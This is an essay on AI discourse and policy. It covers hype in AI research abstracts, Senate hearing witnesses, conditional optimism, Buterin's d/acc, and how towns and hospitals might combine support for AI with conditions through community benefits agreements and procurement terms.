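Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational language in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its use rose by about half between 2015 and 2024, from 1.10 to 1.69 uses per 100 words, and grew far more slowly in papers outside machine learning. A word count doesn't show whether a claim to be groundbreaking is correct, and the field did produce some groundbreaking work in those years. The abstracts also became harder to read, according to formulas based on features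 such as sentence length, although six language models rated the same abstracts as having recently become easier.

A subtler habit is to give a familiar word a narrow technical meaning while still benefiting from its ordinary one. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls this *glosslighting*. It cites an influential paper on getting models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. That paper left open whether such a model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues don't accuse anyone of setting out to deceive, because a word can mislead people whatever the speaker intended.

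Some borrowed words do little harm. Computers have had "memory" for decades, and "reasoning" is harder to object to now that models can write long mathematical proofs. "Alignment" is more worrying because it suggests harmony with human values. A politician could easily mistake the word for a guarantee, when the developer may have checked only how well a model does on a narrow test.

### Who gets a hearing

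Politicians repeat the industry's optimism. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At the first, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but added that his current systems couldn't do this. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification. Leach found that senators often left out such qualifications. Witnesses and senators also treated the spread of AI as unstoppable. Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, at a hearing where two of the three witnesses had signed a letter asking for one.

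Leach attributes these beliefs largely to the industry's influence, but that may be too simple, because some senators evidently arrived with such beliefs. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle. Leach's example of an industry witness using the same metaphor, Nvidia's William Dally, is from the third hearing.

The witness list is stronger evidence of who was heard. Of the 21 people who testified, nine worked for technology companies at the time, although one of the nine was a critic, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper. Several other witnesses were also critics, including Marcus and a former OpenAI employee. Newspaper publishers and broadcasters, whose businesses AI might hurt, sent the heads of their trade associations. Nobody represented a union or a community group, so the subcommittee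 did not hear from organized workers or the neighbors of data centers.

Outside the Senate, hostility drives people out of the debate. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, said in 2025 that he would post less about AI on Bluesky because the subject had become so fraught there. According to Transformer, a fairly well-known left-wing journalist replied that perhaps people could chase him "off the goddamn earth too". On the other side, Marcus says that when AI executives ridicule him, their followers send him hate mail. Disconnect complains that critics of technology often can't get a hearing until the harm is too obvious to ignore.

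Opponents of data centers have done the most to bring new people into the debate. Residents who would never have testified in Washington proposed many of November's ballot measures and got to vote on what companies could build near them. But people who live elsewhere can't vote on these measures, even if they might benefit from a drug discovered with the help of a data center in Ohio, and they usually don't know they have anything at stake. AI companies often claim to speak for such people, but the companies also want their buildings approved. Patients' organizations could speak for some of them more credibly, but none testified at the Senate hearings.

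## Positions that combine hope with opposition

A person can vote against a nearby data center and still hope that AI will help cure their illness. The two don't conflict, because opposing one building doesn't mean opposing the whole technology. Acting on both at once is harder, because a ballot usually offers only yes or no. People therefore have to choose between promoting and opposing AI at particular moments, but the choice doesn't have to be permanent. Several writers have tried to work out what someone who wants to do both should do.

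### Presents and treehouses

In *Conditional Optimism*, Romer describes two kinds of optimist. A complacent optimist feels like a child waiting for presents, while a conditional optimist feels like a child who wants to build a treehouse and knows it will take wood, nails and help from other kids.

Paul Romer, an economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for his work on the sources of technological progress, argues that progress comes from what people do, so policy matters a great deal, and bad policy can encourage the wrong inventions. Writing about natural resources, he noted that over two centuries people increased the amounts they extracted each year by a factor of 100 to 1,000, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. Inventors found cheaper methods so easily that progress seemed to take no effort. In a 2018 interview with Marketplace, he gave fracking as an example of the wrong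 kind of invention, because this impressive set of discoveries made oil and gas cheaper when the world needed better solar power more.

Romer's remedy is a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises steadily, so that inventors start looking right away for ways to avoid it. His optimism therefore includes opposing a technology that works well. A similar policy for AI might make developers pay for a share of the damage their systems do, with the share rising every year on a published schedule. Developers would then have a reason to build safer systems and the time to do it.

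Romer also thinks that pessimism tends to produce denial and apathy, while conditional optimism "brings out the best in us". He cites no experiments to support this, and later climate experiments comparing hope with fear gave mixed results. His economic argument is stronger than this psychological one.

### The missing quadrant

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues launched a research group called STABL. They introduced it with a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take *bottlenecks*, the slow human and institutional steps that limit what AI changes.

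| | Ignores bottlenecks | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Superintelligence will sweep the obstacles away | Reform institutions so that the benefits arrive and the harms don't |
| **Doubts AI's potential** | Little reason to prepare for anything | Protect existing institutions and make AI fit them |

Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives in the top left. They put some of the industry's strongest critics there too, because people who rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities also assume that capabilities will decide everything. People in the bottom right are good at finding bottlenecks and using them to limit AI's effects. Kapoor and colleagues agree that delay can provide useful time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as they think it has in bans on legal advice from AI.

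The main example is medicine. Someone in the top left expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone in the bottom right replies that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply and ask whether testing could also be faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers, and how regulators would have to change.

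Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new drug takes three years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instant, patients would wait eight years instead of eleven. If discovery stayed slow but testing took half as long, they would wait seven. With both improvements, they would wait four. Promoting AI alone would save three of those seven years, and merely pointing out that trials are slow would save none.

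But some bottlenecks exist for good reasons. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026), a consultant, raises the objection that organizations often break controls they later wish they had kept when they redesign themselves quickly. Neely replies that doing nothing isn't neutral, since the tools arrive anyway and old habits then shape how people use them. That is true of offices but less so of medicine, where regulators can keep an untested drug off the market. A safer way to reform drug trials would be to run simulations alongside ordinary trials for several years and see whether they catch the same dangers.

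The chart is a little unfair to Dario Amodei. Kapoor and colleagues link to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the top-left view, but the essay also discusses bottlenecks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own position depends on a forecast they made in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, because methods are invented, turned into products and adopted at different speeds. If they are right, there is time to redesign clinical trials, but there may not be if AI learns to improve itself quickly. That possibility is a good reason for STABL's plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research.

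### What other combined programs ask for

In 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, published on Schneier on Security, for researchers who had come to see AI as a destructive force. They fear that people who could guide the technology will decide it is a lost cause and "sit out that process". They ask scientists to reform the industry by favoring developers who follow ethical norms, to resist harmful uses by documenting them, to use AI responsibly themselves, and to prepare institutions such as universities for disruption.

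Their evidence is stronger for gloom among scientists than for withdrawal from AI. In one survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have positive effects on society. In another, of 232 scientists in 2023, concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. The surveys asked different questions, and a worried scientist may work harder on AI instead of giving up. The essay also praises AI translation for neglected languages, but one of the blog's readers pointed to research suggesting that current models serve minority-language communities badly. People looking for good news can easily miss such problems.

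Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses more on what people build. He set out his views in a 2023 reply to Marc Andreessen's manifesto (Fortune, 2023). He calls his program d/acc, for *defensive acceleration* that is also decentralized and democratic. It aims to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months because buildings already filter their air and 60% of people mask or stay home when a cheap test indicates they should. He also wants new ways to fund such work, since it is often hard to make money from something everyone can copy.

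AI safety researchers objected that Buterin's approach would suit a world where superintelligence was 50 years away, but that it might be only six. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism he received and admitted that his first essay had no real plan to "slow down the bad". He now supports legal liability for people who use, offer or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks. If that weren't enough, he would design industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. Those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two by refusing to sign.

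Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps. Manufacturers would also have to install the chips before anyone was sure the world needed them, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma. The distinction between attack and defense does little to settle more ordinary questions, such as whether an employer should use AI to screen job applicants.

In the Tow Center report *Constructive Technology Criticism*, Sara Watson (2016) argued that criticism could do more than find fault with a technology. Her chapter "Strategies for Constructive Technology Criticism" advises critics to specify which quality of a tool they object to, to assume that its makers mean well, and to answer "What do we want instead?" She concedes that this question is the hardest, and that a critic with a good answer might do better to raise money and build it.

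Her advice about precision would improve most arguments over AI, but her advice about open questions is less convincing. She prefers "How Are We Using Facebook?" to "Is Facebook Making Us Lonely?", but researchers can test whether Facebook makes people lonely, and it might.

Bracy wants a political program. Her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaigns for AI rules in California, but she thinks progressives lack a story that connects such policies to people's children, relationships and sense of dignity. She also thinks much of their recent success comes from the industry's own bad behavior. In New Orleans, she joined religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had been harmed or killed by AI to write a Pro-Human AI Declaration. She had never met 97% of the people there. She wants the left to build on that alliance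 and describe a future that ordinary people can picture, though she doesn't describe one herself.

### A town and a hospital

These programs are easy to agree with in principle, but harder when a town has to vote on a data center, or when a hospital has to decide whether to buy a diagnostic system that is more accurate than its own doctors but available only from the company that owns it.

| Position | Advice to the town | Advice to the hospital |
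|---|---|---|
| Pure advocacy | Vote yes, because AI needs computing power and the town needs tax revenue | Sign now, because delay means missed diagnoses |
| Pure opposition | Vote no, because residents get the noise and someone else gets the profits | Refuse, because one company would control the price |
| Combined | Vote yes only with a binding contract that limits the harm and pays the town | Buy it on terms that let the hospital check it and leave |

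The town's contract would be a *community benefits agreement*, in which a developer makes enforceable promises to the place where it builds. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one of the first for data centers. The developers must use only clean energy, hire locally, report every year and pay $20 million into community development funds, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* adds that the sites can't be louder than the existing background noise at nearby homes and parks.

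The value of such agreements depends on whether they are enforced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center would cost residents $30 million in noise, strained water supplies and higher bills, and bring in $20 million in taxes. Without an agreement, the town would lose $10 million and should vote no. An agreement worth $15 million would turn this into a $5 million gain, but if there is only a 50% chance that the developer keeps its promises, the agreement's expected value is $7.5 million and the town should still expect to lose. It should vote yes only if it is more than two-thirds sure of enforcing the terms. A voter who also cares about distant patients the computing power might help could reasonably accept slightly lower odds of enforcement.

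Lancaster's agreement leaves much of its substance to later plans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026). The same organization then reviewed ten signed agreements in *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026). Several interviewees knew of no data center that had shut down, so promises to clean up after a closure are largely untested. Local officials also said an agreement can't make up for gaps in a town's zoning rules.

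Towns can ask for these terms mainly because other towns have refused data centers. Cheuk (2026), in *'An imperfect solution' gains traction in data center fight*, reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 proposed data centers in the first three months of 2026. An organizer in Appalachia told her that communities had little leverage against Google or Meta two years earlier and now have a lot. Combining hope with opposition therefore works better when some people nearby are purely opposed.

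The hospital has more to lose by refusing. Suppose it sees 10,000 patients a year with puzzling symptoms, and its doctors diagnose 80% of them correctly while the system would get 88% right. Refusing the system would mean 800 more wrong diagnoses a year. But if the doctors stop making these diagnoses themselves, they may lose the skill, and the company could then raise its price to nearly what it would cost the hospital to manage without the system.

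Under a combined position, the hospital would test the system on its own patients first, sign contracts for a year or two at a time, and keep its records in a form that a competitor's software can read. Doctors would still diagnose some patients unaided. If they did this for one patient in ten, the hospital would give up about 80 of the 800 extra correct diagnoses, or fewer if the system checked their answers afterwards, but it would still be able to stop using the system. Buterin's program would add public money for an open-source rival.

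Kapoor and colleagues' drug-trial example suggests also looking at what happens after the diagnosis. If the hospital's specialists can treat only 300 more patients a year, the other 500 get a correct diagnosis and join a waiting list. The hospital might then help more people by hiring specialists than by haggling over the software.

### Evasion, force and cover

Someone who only ever gives conditional support may never have to say yes or no. If the developer's contract is unfinished on the day of the vote, for example, the combined position seems to offer no advice. Supporters can avoid this by announcing beforehand what they will do if the conditions aren't met. For a town, the answer should usually be no, because it loses most of its leverage once it approves the project, and a developer can come back with a better offer. For the hospital, a short trial is probably the better default, because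 a refusal harms its patients.

A list of conditions, such as a schedule for testing generators, also lacks the force of a simple demand like "No data center," which fits on a yard sign. Several people told the Federation of American Scientists that local complaints had shifted within a year from particular problems, such as noise, to blanket opposition. A lawyer who works with Midwestern communities told Cheuk that more of those communities want to stop data centers than to negotiate.

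Campaigners can answer that they use a simple demand to gain leverage, then use that leverage to negotiate detailed terms. The NAACP, the American civil rights organization, runs a campaign called Stop Dirty Data Centers but also supplies a model agreement that ties a developer's payments to measures such as the power and water its project uses. Abre' Conner, who directs its environmental work, told Cheuk that some projects go ahead no matter how strongly residents object. Switching demands can still leave supporters feeling betrayed. Hyundai's union began the year by threatening to keep out every robot, and almost four in ten of the members who voted rejected the deal it later negotiated.

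The most serious worry is that conditions make projects look acceptable even when the people who negotiated those conditions would never have chosen the projects. Malito, Ronda and Forman (2026) recommended such agreements in *Community Benefits Agreements Can Build Trust in Data Center Projects*, which a property-industry publication ran the day after voters restricted data centers across the country. The payments can be small relative to the cost of a project. The 20 canceled projects were worth more than $41.7 billion, or about $2.1 billion each, so a payment like Lancaster's $20 million would be around 1% of the average project's cost.

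Liza Paudel of the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit, told Cheuk that "an imperfect solution is still better than nothing". That is a good reply when the project would go ahead anyway, but every developer has a reason to claim that it would, and the cancellations show that this often isn't true. Residents can judge this better if they know what the developer is offering. According to the Federation of American Scientists, many towns negotiate under nondisclosure agreements, which leave residents few chances to influence the terms. A town that wants to bargain without giving the project political cover could start by publishing the whole contract before anyone votes.
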